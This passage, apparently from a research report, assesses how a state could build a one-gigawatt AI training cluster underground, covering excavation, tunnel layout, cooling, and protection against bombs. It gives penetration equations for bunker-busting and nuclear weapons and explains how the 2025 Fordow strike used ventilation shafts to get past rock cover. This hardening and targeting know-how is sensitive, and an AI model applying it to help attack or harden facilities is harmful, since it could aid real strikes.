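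An 80 MW load would also leave little equipment in reserve. The 2021 slides rated the level now in use at 40 MW with full backup systems, or 80 MW without them. That level has 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each, and 80 MW of computers would need 11. This margin is acceptable in peacetime, but an operator who expected attacks would want more spare equipment and might have to run fewer computers to get it.

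Floor space may limit Lefdal less than power and cooling do. The company has advertised 75 halls totaling 120,000 square meters, according to Data Center Dynamics. If every hall held 10 MW of computers, they would draw 750 MW, which is within the range of 714 to 833 MW available for computing in the reference cluster. This is only a rough upper bound, because the halls vary in size and the extra transformers and heat exchangers would also need room. But it suggests that a large old mine could hold most of a gigawatt cluster's racks, although Lefdal has never advertised more than a fraction of the power needed to run them.

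Lefdal's nine years of growth to 40 MW are weak evidence of how fast a government could build, because the company adds halls as customers sign contracts and it started with a finished mine. Larry Hall, the owner of Survival Condo, estimates that a new underground data center would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for one on the surface. The slowdown he describes is well below the factor of three to five that Hendrycks and colleagues gave. However, Hall sells bunkers, and the builders who spoke to Jones in 2025 cited no completed projects.

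## Excavating space for a gigawatt of computers

The reference cluster would require excavating about a million cubic meters of rock, give or take a factor of two. That volume is the first thing that determines whether a one-gigawatt underground data center takes three years to build or ten. Engineers have dug larger spaces several times, so size alone doesn't rule the project out. The digging time is harder to estimate, as is how well a training cluster would work in a set of tunnels.

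### How much rock has to come out

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | The full 1 GW goes to racks of 120 kW | 8,300 racks |
| Rack floor | 5 m² per rack, aisles included | 42,000 m² |
| Total floor | Electrical rooms, pumps and access take another 58,000 m² | 100,000 m² |
| Cavern | One floor, 10 m high | 1 million m³ |
| Spoil | Broken rock fills 1.5 times the space of solid rock | 1.5 million m³ |

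The rack count is on the high side, because Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* rates eight racks with their support equipment at 1.2 MW, or 150 kW per rack, and cooling also needs power. Five square meters per rack is about ten times the rack's own footprint, which leaves room for aisles, pipes and network cabinets.

The 58,000 square meters for everything else is the least certain number in the table. As a rough check, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has about 111,000 square meters in three buildings for hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to Converge Digest, so 100,000 square meters for about half a million GPUs looks reasonable. Neither total includes outdoor chillers or a power plant, and putting those underground too would require more excavation.

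Access tunnels could add a lot to the excavation. The state developer JTC built oil storage caverns under Jurong Island in Singapore. Amberg Engineering's *Jurong Rock Cavern* puts the first phase at about 3 million cubic meters of excavation for 1.47 million of storage. The rest went into access and operation tunnels and into galleries that maintain the water pressure around the oil. A data center would need access tunnels but not those galleries, so 2 million cubic meters is a sensible upper figure. Stacking the equipment on two floors throughout would cut the volume to half a million cubic meters. Racks are little more than 2 meters tall, so both floors could fit in a cavern 10 meters high.

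Racks with five times the power would reduce the digging by only about a third, because the transformers and pumps would still have to handle the same gigawatt and their 58,000 square meters of rooms would stay. For its current Vera Rubin racks, Nvidia specifies 40,000 GPUs in a 100 MW site, or 5,600 racks per gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* describes racks of up to 600 kW, which Nvidia planned to ship in late 2027. A gigawatt could power at most 1,700 of those. At 5 square meters per rack, total floor space falls from 100,000 square meters to 86,000 with Vera Rubin and 66,000 with the 600 kW racks.

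### Caverns that already exist

| Site | Purpose | Rock removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baihetan, China | Hydropower | 25 million m³ | About 4 years for the underground works |
| Jurong, Singapore | Oil storage | 3 million m³ | 9 years of construction |
| LG-2, Quebec | Hydropower | 2.8 million m³ | – |
| Gjøvik, Norway | Olympic ice hockey | 0.14 million m³ | 9 months of blasting and roof support |
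| Tverrfjellet, Norway | Copper and zinc mine | 15 million tons of ore | 25 years |

The Baihetan hydropower station has a main hall under each bank of the Jinsha River, and either one could hold the whole reference cluster. *Key technical innovations in the construction of Baihetan Hydropower Station Project* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) gives the hall's dimensions as 438 by 34 by 88.7 meters, or about 1.3 million cubic meters if it is treated as a box. Eight floors 10 meters apart would provide 119,000 square meters of floor space. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the underground works took four years. The whole project took much longer, with preparations beginning in October 2010 and the first generators starting in June 2021 (Zhang, 2024, *The Baihetan Hydropower Station Project in Jinsha River*).

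### Blasting, boring and the rock itself

Crews dig most large caverns by drilling and blasting. They drill a pattern of holes a few meters deep into the rock face, fill them with explosives, fire them, clear the fumes and haul out the broken rock. Then they bolt the roof, spray it with concrete and start the next round. At Jurong, each blast moved the face forward by up to 5 meters, and crews fired several a day, The National reported. A cavern took about one and a half to two years to excavate, according to Lim (2014), although one 5-meter blast a day would cover its 340-meter length in ten weeks. The caverns are 27 meters high, too tall to blast in one piece. Crews normally open the top of such a cavern first, secure the roof and then work down in layers.

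A tunnel boring machine instead grinds away the whole face with a rotating head. In good rock, a large one may advance 10 meters or more per day. At Lefdal's street width of 13 meters, the reference cluster needs about 7.7 km of tunnel, which would take a single machine roughly two years. Manufacturing and assembling the machine might add another year, and it would lose time turning around between short parallel tunnels. Boring machines are better suited to long access and cooling-water tunnels than to the halls, where blasting lets many crews work on different faces at once.

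Narrow tunnels are usually safer to dig than wide halls. The rock above a tunnel forms a natural arch, and the bolts mainly hold up the loose rock beneath it. A wider tunnel has a higher arch, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the weight of loose rock over each meter of tunnel. Two parallel tunnels with the same total width carry only half as much. (They should also stand up better to the shock of a bomb.)

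In good rock, though, very wide halls are possible. The hockey hall at Gjøvik is 61 meters wide and has only 25 to 55 meters of rock above it. *Guide to EUROCK 2025 Pre-Congress tour* (Olsson and Nilsen) explains that natural sideways pressure in the gneiss squeezes the roof together. The roof moved by only about 7 millimeters. Crews installed bolts every 2.5 meters and 10 centimeters of sprayed concrete, but only three of the eight bolts fitted with gauges showed any load. *Excavation of World's Largest Underground Powerhouse* (Hamel and Nixon, 1978) describes exceptionally good gneiss at LG-2, which needed rock bolts and only patches of sprayed concrete.

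Baihetan's builders had much worse rock, a brittle basalt under high stress, crossed by faults that soften when wet. Wang and Zhang mention a risk that the high walls would fail catastrophically. The builders left about 60 meters of rock between the main hall and the neighboring transformer hall, anchored the roof before opening the main hall, and dug in small blocks. *Deciphering the Time-Dependent Deformation and Failure Mechanism of the Large Underground Powerhouse* (Zu, Tao and Wang, 2025) models how the rock kept deforming over time and finds that extra reinforcement in the worst places greatly slowed the damage. A dam has to be on a river, so a government looking for a bunker site has more freedom to choose a mountain with good rock, although it also needs cooling and power nearby.

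Groundwater can slow a dig even in strong rock. Crews often inject cement grout under high pressure into the rock ahead of the excavation face. *Publication 26* (2020), a handbook from the Norwegian Tunnelling Society (NFF), covers this method. Grouting reduces leaks but rarely stops them all, so a site below the water table needs drains and pumps for as long as it operates.

### Fitting a cluster into tunnels

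The pillars of rock left between the tunnels spread the computers out. The 7.7 km of tunnel would make 77 streets of 100 meters each. If the builders put a row of streets on each side of a central avenue and left pillars as wide as the streets, the complex would be about 1 km long and more than 200 meters wide. If the pillars were twice as wide as the streets, which is close to the proportion at Baihetan, it would be 1.5 km long.

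That distance is long for the cables connecting the racks. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) explains that a traditional hallway layout puts racks far enough apart to delay the signals between them, so Fairwater has racks on two floors. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, a guide for its older H100 systems, limits any cable path in its InfiniBand network to 50 meters, half the length of one street.

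Newer optical links reach much farther, and light takes only about 5 microseconds to travel 1 km of fiber. The operator could also put the chips that exchange the most data in the same street. At 5 square meters per rack, one floor of a street holds about 260 racks, or nearly 19,000 GPUs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that Fairwater draws about 140 kW per rack and 1,360 kW per row, which implies about ten racks per row. Such a row is about 6 meters long and would fit crosswise in a street. The cluster would probably run somewhat slower than one in a compact building, but distances of a kilometer or so don't look prohibitive.

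A GB300 NVL72 rack weighs about 1,360 kg, according to Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*. A concrete slab on rock can carry that easily, but an upper floor needs a strong steel frame. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists the weight of the second story among the design problems at Fairwater, along with routing the cables and coolant pipes.

Smoke is more dangerous underground because it has few ways out. It can spread along a tunnel roof, reach racks far from the fire and block the exits. Each street therefore needs fire doors, a way to extract smoke and a second exit, all of which require more digging. But solid rock separates the streets, so a fire that would spread through a large open hall might destroy only one of them. If the owner opens the site in stages, crews blasting next door would also produce a lot of smoke and dust, which Nvidia's guide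 requires operators to filter out of the incoming air.

The traffic needed to refit a bunker with new chips looks manageable, although Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the job would be miserable. Replacing 8,300 racks in 150 days means moving about 55 new racks in and 55 old ones out each day, a few truckloads in each direction. Excavation needs far more traffic, since 1.5 million cubic meters of spoil fills about 100,000 trucks of 15 cubic meters each, or about 250 loads per day over 13 months. Tunnels wide enough for those trucks are wide enough for racks, unless the owner later narrows the entrances for protection. An owner who expects to replace the chips every few years therefore has to choose between fast refits and narrow entrances.

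### How long the digging takes

Multiconsult, an engineering firm that worked on the Gjøvik hall, says the blasting and roof support took nine months, or about 15,600 cubic meters per month. Five teams working in parallel at that rate would remove 1 million cubic meters in 13 months and 2 million in 26. Digging tunnels to reach the halls might take another six months to a year before all five teams could start. For data centers on the surface, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior and installing racks. If that takes as long underground, the whole project would take two to three and a half years, not counting surveys and design.

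This estimate is optimistic. Gjøvik was a single hall in rock that engineers already knew well, because the town had dug a swimming pool next to it in 1974. At Jurong, JTC began studies in 2001 and had a detailed design by mid-2008, according to TankTerminals' *Subterranean warehouse in Singapore*. The first two caverns opened in 2014 and the last three were finished in 2017, according to JTC's *B&I CentEx*. The rock at Jurong was folded and faulted, and crews worked 130 meters below the seabed through two vertical shafts. A hillside site should be much faster to dig because trucks can drive straight in.

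If a surface campus typically takes two years to reach a gigawatt, a determined state with good rock might need up to twice as long underground, while a project that went like Jurong would need seven times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate three to five times as long, which falls between the two. Their estimate seems too pessimistic for a government that has already surveyed a suitable mountain, and about right or even optimistic for one that hasn't.

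In the United States, part of the digging time might not delay a data center's opening. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build in most markets, while the average wait for power is four years. A developer who applied for a grid connection on the first day of digging could have the caverns ready before the electricity arrived. The fastest builders avoid this wait by running their own gas turbines, so the full digging time would delay their opening.

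Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, according to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, so about three generations would come out during a three-year excavation. The owner can wait until the halls are nearly ready to buy chips, and then install the latest ones. The risk is that the halls have to be designed before those chips exist. A Rubin GPU draws up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for the previous generation (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). Pipes and cables laid out for current racks might be in the wrong places for later ones. Liquid removes all the heat from Rubin's computing trays, whereas air removed 15% in the previous generation, so the halls need less ventilation, which is an advantage in tunnels.

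### Reusing mines

A suitable mine would save most of the digging, as it did at Lefdal, but it is hard to find one with enough space in the right shape. At Tverrfjellet, miners removed 15 million tons of ore between 1968 and 1993. At about 4 tons per cubic meter, that is nearly 4 million cubic meters, several times what the cluster needs. Olsson and Nilsen note that one of its halls could hold both Trondheim's cathedral and a church. But the large halls are now flooded. An owner would have to pump them out, inspect walls that nobody has maintained for over thirty years, and build floors inside spaces that miners shaped to follow the ore.

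Even at Lefdal, with its regular streets and its fjord, the developers hope for only 400 MW. Few mines are likely to be that convenient, so a state that wanted a gigawatt in one place would probably have to dig much of the space itself.

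## How much protection rock gives against bombs

A bomb can damage a buried room by penetrating the rock toward it before exploding, or by exploding farther away and sending a shock through the rock that collapses the room or breaks what is inside. Conventional bombs have to penetrate because their shock fades within about ten meters. Nuclear weapons hardly penetrate at all, but their shock can collapse a hall hundreds of meters down.

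### How deep a bomb can dig

Isaac Newton found a rough rule for how far a fast projectile travels into a target. The projectile has to push the material ahead of it out of the way, and it stops once it has pushed aside about its own mass. For a cylinder, this gives:

depth ≈ length of the projectile × density of the projectile ÷ density of the target

The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, the largest American bunker-busting bomb, is 6.2 meters long and 80 centimeters wide and weighs 12,300 kg, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Treated as a cylinder, it has an average density of about 3.9 tons per cubic meter, compared with about 2.7 for rock, so Newton's rule gives a penetration depth of about 9 meters.

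Speed doesn't appear in the rule, because Newton assumed a projectile so fast that the strength of the target hardly matters. The rule also assumes that the material moves aside as fast as the projectile moves forward, which isn't true of a bomb with a sharp nose. Weapon designers therefore use equations fitted to test results. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, published the best-known one in 1967, and Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, updated it. For heavy penetrators, in metric units, it is:

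D = 0.0000175 × S × N × (m/A)^0.7 × (V − 30.5)

D is the penetration depth in meters, and S measures how easily a bomb penetrates the ground. N depends on the shape of the nose, m is the mass in kilograms, A is the cross-section in square meters and V is the impact speed in meters per second. Doubling the speed roughly doubles the depth, while doubling the mass without making the bomb wider increases the depth by about 60%.

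How deep a bomb penetrates depends most on the type of ground. The US National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) uses a penetrability index, S, of 0.76 for medium-strength rock, 1.3 for low-strength rock and 8 for silty clay. The same bomb therefore goes about ten times deeper into silty clay than into medium-strength rock.

### What the GBU-57 can reach

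The table compares commonly published depths for the GBU-57 with the results of both formulas. The values in the Young column are for a sharp-nosed bomb striking at 500 meters per second, which the National Research Council considers a reasonable maximum for a heavy bomb dropped from high altitude.

| Material | Published depth | Newton | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silty clay | 60 m or more (for unspecified "ground") | 13 m | 78 m |
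| Rock | 40 m | 9 m | 7 m (medium strength) to 13 m (low strength) |
| Concrete, 5,000 psi | 61 m | 10 m | 2 to 10 m |
| Concrete, 10,000 psi | 7.9 m | 10 m | – |

The published 60 meters looks right for soil but far too high for rock. The two concrete figures are also inconsistent, since doubling the strength of concrete shouldn't cut the depth by a factor of eight. FDD's *Bunker Buster* (2025) gives at least 200 feet (60 meters) without specifying the material, and suggests that newer models may go deeper. The test results are secret, so the bomb may go deeper than Young's equation predicts. Uneven rock can also help it, and the National Research Council mentions tests in which penetrators went up to 50% deeper than expected. Even so, getting through 20 meters of solid rock would be a very good result for the bomb.

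A bomb's explosion does damage somewhat deeper than the bomb itself penetrates. The GBU-57 carries about 2.4 tons of explosive. The range of a shock grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, and scaling down the National Research Council's nuclear calculations on this basis suggests that the GBU-57's charge could collapse a wide hall about 10 meters away. Adding this distance to the penetration depth, a single bomb threatens halls down to about 20 meters in medium-strength rock and 30 meters in weak rock.

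Several bombs dropped into the same hole could go deeper than one. If each bomb dug 7 meters, reaching a hall under 90 meters of medium-strength rock would take at least ten bombs. It would probably take more, because rubble falls back into the hole and some bombs miss it. This helps explain why American planners looked for another way into Fordow.

### The strike on Fordow

Iran dug the Fordow uranium enrichment plant into a mountain. Michigan Public (2025) reported that it lies under nearly 90 meters of rock. Iran designed the plant for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium. Even at a few hundred watts each, they would draw only about 1 MW in total.

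General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the planning in a briefing published by the Pentagon's specialist agency on buried targets, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA, 2025). A DTRA officer began studying Fordow's geology, excavated rock, ventilation and electrical systems in 2009. A second officer soon joined the work, which lasted more than 15 years. Caine said the officers realized that no existing weapon could destroy the site and helped industry develop the GBU-57. The bomb first flew in 2008, so they can only have helped with its later development. Scientific American adds that the military wanted a way to hit such sites without breaking the taboo on nuclear weapons.

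On June 22, 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s on Iran, the bomb's first use in war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)*. Twelve fell on Fordow, six at each of two ventilation shafts that Iran had capped with concrete a few days earlier. Caine said the first bomb at each shaft broke the cap, and the next four went down the opening at more than 1,000 feet (300 meters) per second and exploded inside the complex. The sixth was a spare in case one failed. He said most of the damage came from blast and pressure tearing through the open tunnels.

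The strike is weak evidence of how much rock a GBU-57 can penetrate, because the planners aimed at shafts Iran had already dug. If a hall under 90 meters of rock has a straight shaft to the surface, its protection against a bomb aimed at the shaft is roughly what the shaft's concrete cap provides.

### Disagreement over the damage

Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said on June 23 that he expected "very significant" damage underground but that no one could yet assess it fully, The Irish Times (2025) reported. He later said that Fordow's centrifuges were "no longer operational", according to Ynet's *IAEA chief*. That is plausible even if the halls are still standing, because centrifuges spin so fast that a modest jolt can wreck them. But Michigan Public reported three days after the strike that the bomb might not have worked.

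American officials disagreed about how far the strikes had set Iran back (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay at a few months, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said years, and President Trump said decades. A Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years. These estimates are for the whole nuclear program, including uranium stored elsewhere, so the delay could be only months even if Fordow was wrecked.

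Inspectors have not been able to determine how badly the bombing damaged Fordow. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular, unexplained activity at bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), lists damage from the new war at Natanz, at a heavy-water plant and near the Bushehr reactor, but no new damage at Fordow. Either the attackers thought Fordow was already out of action or they had other priorities. Inspectors still had no access to the site nearly a year after it was bombed.

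An attacker could more easily tell whether a gigawatt cluster was running, because it must release its heat somewhere. But if the heat stopped, the attacker wouldn't know whether the chips were destroyed or the owner had shut the cluster down for maintenance.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain is a granite mountain near Natanz with a tunnel complex inside. Ynet's *'Deeper, larger and more fortified'* (2026) reports that the complex was still untouched after both wars, as of July 2026. It puts the depth at 80 meters or more and suggests the complex may be immune to the largest bombs. Analysts usually call it deeper than Fordow, but 80 meters is slightly less than Fordow's reported depth, so how much deeper it is remains uncertain.

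The rock is only one reason the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain site. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*, writes that Western intelligence had watched centrifuges being moved in since the fall of 2025. An attack would require proof of nuclear activity there, new stocks of American bunker bombs and planning accurate to within meters. The United States used 14 GBU-57s in one night, and a campaign against several mountains could use up the supply before every target was hit.

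Opinions differ on whether bombs would work against Pickaxe. According to Croucher, Trump said in early November that hitting it was "not a big deal" and would take an hour. *What is Pickaxe Mountain?* (Vujanovic, 2026) reported that it could be out of reach. By Young's equation, a bomb would not penetrate far into granite, so an attack would probably have to use the openings again. *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) links new work at an American test site in New Mexico to this problem. Croucher argues that uncertainty protects Pickaxe more than granite does, because an attacker could not prove that a strike had destroyed everything.

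Iran evidently still thinks digging is worthwhile. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes another buried site near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Visible work began there in December 2025, six months after the bombing of Fordow. The finished site should cover about 19 square miles (49 square kilometers). Its purpose is unclear, but one analyst thought it could be a missile base.

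### North Korea's tunnels

North Korea has probably dug more military tunnels than any other country, but outsiders have seen very few of them. South Korea found four under the border between 1974 and 1990, apparently meant for an invasion. The best known is about 1.6 km long, 2 meters wide and 2 meters high. North Korea also tested six nuclear bombs in tunnels at Punggye-ri between 2006 and 2017.

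Outside analysts usually estimate that there are several thousand underground sites, including artillery shelters near the border, aircraft hangars, arms factories and command posts. They infer the sites' size and depth mostly from satellite images, intelligence and defectors' accounts.

The National Research Council counted about 10,000 hardened or buried targets in the territory of potential American adversaries, of which about 2,000 had a major strategic function. It described some typical designs without naming the countries. One is a missile tunnel under 120 meters of soil and limestone, with two entrances and a concrete lining up to a meter thick. Another is a command post under 400 to 700 meters of sandstone.

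These sites show that a state can excavate in thousands of places, but they are poor models for a data center. The 1.6 km border tunnel has a volume of about 6,400 cubic meters, less than 1% of what the reference cluster needs. A tunnel 2 meters wide is also much harder to collapse than a computer hall.

### Nuclear earth penetrators

A nuclear bomb that explodes in the air or on the surface wastes most of its energy above ground. If it explodes a few meters down, much more of the energy goes into the rock as shock. The National Research Council calculated that a 300-kiloton weapon (equal to 300,000 tons of TNT) exploding 3 meters down would do about as much damage to a deep tunnel as a 5.6-megaton weapon on the surface. Going deeper than 3 meters adds only a little more shock and raises the risk that the weapon breaks on the way down.

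The National Research Council gives these depths for destroying a buried target with high probability:

| Nuclear yield | Depth it can reach |
|---|---|
| Under 10 kilotons, delivered precisely | 85 m |
| 300 kilotons | about 200 m |
| 1 megaton | about 300 m |

The depths in the table aren't hard limits. A 300-kiloton penetrator that lands within about 10 meters of its aim point has roughly an even chance of collapsing a tunnel at 350 to 400 meters, and an attacker can also use a second weapon. But the calculations assume the attacker knows exactly where the target is, and the weapon gets through the defenses and works. Even then, the predicted shock could be wrong by a factor of two.

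Evidence on how tunnels fail comes from only eight underground nuclear tests. In the two tests in granite, in 1962 and 1966, every structure in an excavation 5 meters wide or more collapsed completely, even though the engineers had tried to make them survive. Some narrower, very heavily reinforced tunnels withstood about three times the pressure that wrecked the others. The reference cluster's streets are 13 meters wide, so its builders should expect them to fare like the structures that collapsed.

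Some command posts were too deep for any American weapon in 2005, and a state with a tall enough mountain could put a cluster at the same depth. But depth doesn't protect the shafts, and a longer route to the surface makes power and cooling harder to supply.

Moderate depth still gives a lot of protection, because it forces an attacker to choose between hitting the openings and using a nuclear weapon. A nuclear penetrator can't dig deep enough to contain its own explosion. The National Research Council notes that containing a 300-kiloton explosion would require a depth of about 800 meters and a carefully sealed hole. It estimates that casualties would range from hundreds in remote areas to more than a million near cities. A state might well decide that stopping a rival's training run doesn't justify such an attack.

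### Newer penetrators

Newer weapons seem unlikely to reduce the protection rock gives by much. The GBU-57 has gone through several versions, and its new fuze passed a test drop on a tunnel in 2020 and full-scale tests in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A better fuze helps the bomb explode in the right place but doesn't make it penetrate deeper. The US Air Force is also developing a lighter successor, the Next Generation Penetrator, and South Korea has built the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile with a reported warhead of about 8 tons, for use against North Korean bunkers.

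A missile can hit faster than a falling bomb, but its useful speed is limited because its internal parts must survive the deceleration. The National Research Council estimated that a slim penetrator hitting medium-strength rock at 1,000 meters per second would go only 7.2 meters deep. At higher speeds, the deceleration would exceed 10,000 times gravity, the most those parts could survive.

In the 1990s, the United States adapted an existing nuclear bomb to make the B61-11, which can penetrate hard or frozen soil. In 2003 it began studying a stronger design, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, but Congress stopped funding it in 2005.

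### How large a target the cluster is

The cluster's layout strongly affects how much damage a conventional bomb could do. If a GBU-57 broke into one of 77 separate streets, solid rock and good blast doors could confine the damage to a little over 1% of the floor space. The same bomb could send blast through the entire cluster if all the computers stood in one large cavern, like the main hall at Baihetan.

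Separate streets help much less against a nuclear weapon. If the kilometer-long complex is 200 meters deep, a 300-kiloton penetrator that can collapse halls up to 400 meters away could destroy as much as 700 meters of it, and two could destroy all of it. The attacker wouldn't need great accuracy, because a weapon that missed by 100 meters would still land above computers.

### What shock does to racks and pipes

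Ground shock can break computers even in a hall that stays standing. The National Research Council calculated that a 300-kiloton penetrator would move the rock at 15 meters per second at a distance of 307 meters, 10 at 359 meters and 5 at 464 meters. If the speed keeps falling at the same rate with distance, it reaches 1 meter per second at about 850 meters. A floor that reaches that speed within a hundredth of a second subjects a rack bolted to it to about 10 times the force of gravity (10 g). Manufacturers typically rate running servers for brief shocks of only several g. A nuclear weapon might therefore wreck unprotected racks at twice the distance at which it collapses the hall.

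A conventional bomb poses much less of this danger. By the same scaling, the speed of the rock falls to 1 meter per second within about 25 meters of an exploding GBU-57. A GBU-57 that missed the openings would do little to a cluster under 80 meters of strong rock.

Spring-mounted floors reduce the shock by giving the racks more time to pick up speed. With a simple spring, the peak acceleration is the speed of the floor squared, divided by the distance the spring can move:

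| Speed of the floor | Spring movement | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 10 cm | 1 g |
| 3 m/s | 30 cm | 3 g |
| 5 m/s | 50 cm | 5 g |

The buildings inside Cheyenne Mountain already stand on more than a thousand steel springs. For the cluster, springs would be useful where the hall survives but the floor moves violently, roughly 450 to 850 meters from the explosion of a 300-kiloton weapon. They would not protect the racks if the roof fell.

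The racks weigh about 11,000 tons in total, which is manageable, but the pipes and cables are harder to deal with. A rigid pipe that runs from fixed rock to a moving floor will probably snap and spray water over live electrical equipment. Builders could put each row of ten racks on one platform with its own pump and heat exchanger, so that only the main water pipes and cables cross the gap. This would still require about 830 platforms, each with flexible hoses that can move half a meter in any direction without leaking.

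## Removing a gigawatt of heat from underground

The reference cluster turns nearly all of its 1 GW of electricity into heat, because chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. That heat must be removed continuously while the cluster runs at full power. A power plant inside the mountain would add more heat. The U.S. Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983), a manual for bunker engineers, warns that cooling and power systems sealed off from the outside air can determine the cost of an entire facility.

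One equation gives the flow of water or air that the cluster needs:

Q = m × c × ΔT

Q is the heat in watts, m is the flow of fluid in kilograms per second, c is the energy that warms 1 kg of the fluid by 1 °C, and ΔT is the fluid's rise in temperature in °C. The value of c is about 4,190 joules for water and 1,005 for air.

### Water, vapor and air

Removing 1 GW of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes a flow of 24,000 kg, or 24 cubic meters, per second. At 3 meters per second, that flow fits through a tunnel 3.2 meters in diameter, with a second tunnel to carry the warm water away. Lefdal uses fjord water in the same way on a much smaller scale. Coastal nuclear plants use seawater on a larger scale, since a reactor that generates 1 GW of electricity sheds about 2 GW of heat. Pumping 24 cubic meters per second against the equivalent of a 10-meter lift takes only about 3 MW.

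Evaporation needs far less water, because each kilogram that evaporates absorbs about 2.4 million joules, nearly 60 times as much as a kilogram that warms by 10 °C. The cluster would evaporate about 36,000 tonnes a day. The Army manual's rule of 55 cubic feet per megawatt-hour gives 37,000 tonnes. Cooling towers also have to drain some water before the salts in it become too concentrated, which could add a third. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* puts the consumption of conventional towers at 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, or 27,000 tonnes a day for a gigawatt. That is lower, probably because it is an annual average and in cool weather some of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water.

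Air is the hardest coolant to bring underground. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per degree as the same volume of air. Even if the air warms by 20 °C, the cluster needs about 41,000 cubic meters of it per second. At 10 meters per second, that requires over 4,000 square meters of duct cross-section, equal to 20 of Lefdal's streets. The outgoing air needs the same area again.

Cheyenne Mountain is an example of normal bunker ventilation. EPA's *Statement of Basis, Cheyenne Mountain Space Force Station* (2024), a wastewater permit document, describes two vertical exhaust stacks, each about 12 feet (3.7 meters) wide. They carry generator exhaust, stale air and vapor from the cooling towers, and the base usually needs only one of them. The cluster would need nearly 400 stacks of that size to blow out its hot air.

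Fans would also use a lot of power. According to the U.S. Army, they quickly become the largest auxiliary load once the pressure loss in the ducts exceeds about 5 inches of water (1,250 pascals). At that pressure and 70% efficiency, the cluster's fans would draw over 70 MW. Blast valves and dust filters add to the pressure loss.

The Army estimates that cooling towers inside the mountain would need about half as much air as dry radiators. Hot coolant could reduce this further. If the air left the towers at 45 °C and fully saturated with vapor, about 5,000 cubic meters per second might be enough. The intake and exhaust ducts would then each need a cross-section of roughly 500 square meters, which is conceivable but still very large for openings in a bunker.

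### Why the rock cannot absorb the heat

A bunker designer would like to skip all these openings and let the mountain soak up the heat, but rock absorbs far too little, as the example of a single street at Lefdal showed. For a flat wall that stays at a constant temperature, the heat flow into the rock is:

q = k × ΔT ÷ √(π × α × t)

Here k is the thermal conductivity of the rock, about 3 watts per meter per °C, ΔT is how much hotter the wall is than the undisturbed rock, and t is the time in seconds. The diffusivity α, about 1.3 millionths of a square meter per second, measures how fast heat spreads through the rock. The heat flow halves each time t quadruples. The table uses a ΔT of 30 °C.

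| Time since the wall warmed up | Heat flow into the rock | Wall needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 150 W/m² | 7 km² |
| 1 month | 27 W/m² | 37 km² |
| 1 year | 8 W/m² | 125 km² |
| 10 years | 2.5 W/m² | 400 km² |

The 77 streets of the reference cluster have a combined wall, floor and ceiling area of only about 0.45 square kilometers. After a year, they would pass 3.6 MW into the rock, or 0.4% of the heat. Tunnels pass somewhat more heat than flat walls because it spreads out in all directions, but less than twice as much.

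Releasing heat into an underground space has already caused problems at a much smaller scale. *Colossal Cave Network Needed Evaporative Cooling* (Vastyan) describes a huge limestone mine in Missouri that a company rents out as storage and office space. A government tenant with about 46,000 square meters, slightly more than the cluster's rack floor, installed 23 air conditioners that blew their heat into the cave. Over about a decade, some spaces warmed to 90 to 100 °F (32 to 38 °C), up from a natural 65 to 70 °F, and the neighbors complained.

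In 2022 contractors drilled shafts to the surface and connected two evaporative coolers above ground. Within about a year the cave was 30 °F cooler. The coolers have a combined capacity of 330 tons of refrigeration, or about 1.2 MW, so a very large cave had overheated from roughly a thousandth of the reference cluster's heat.

The rock at Cheyenne Mountain is at 50 to 55 °F (10 to 13 °C), but an engineer there told Route Fifty that his team spent most of its effort cooling the buildings (*Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain*, 1998). The complex then had about 450 personal computers and 50 mainframes.

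### Warm coolant and smaller coolers

AI chips no longer need cold water, which helps bunker designers. Nvidia says its Rubin racks accept coolant at up to 45 °C and return it at about 55 °C. The coolant is three quarters water and one quarter propylene glycol.

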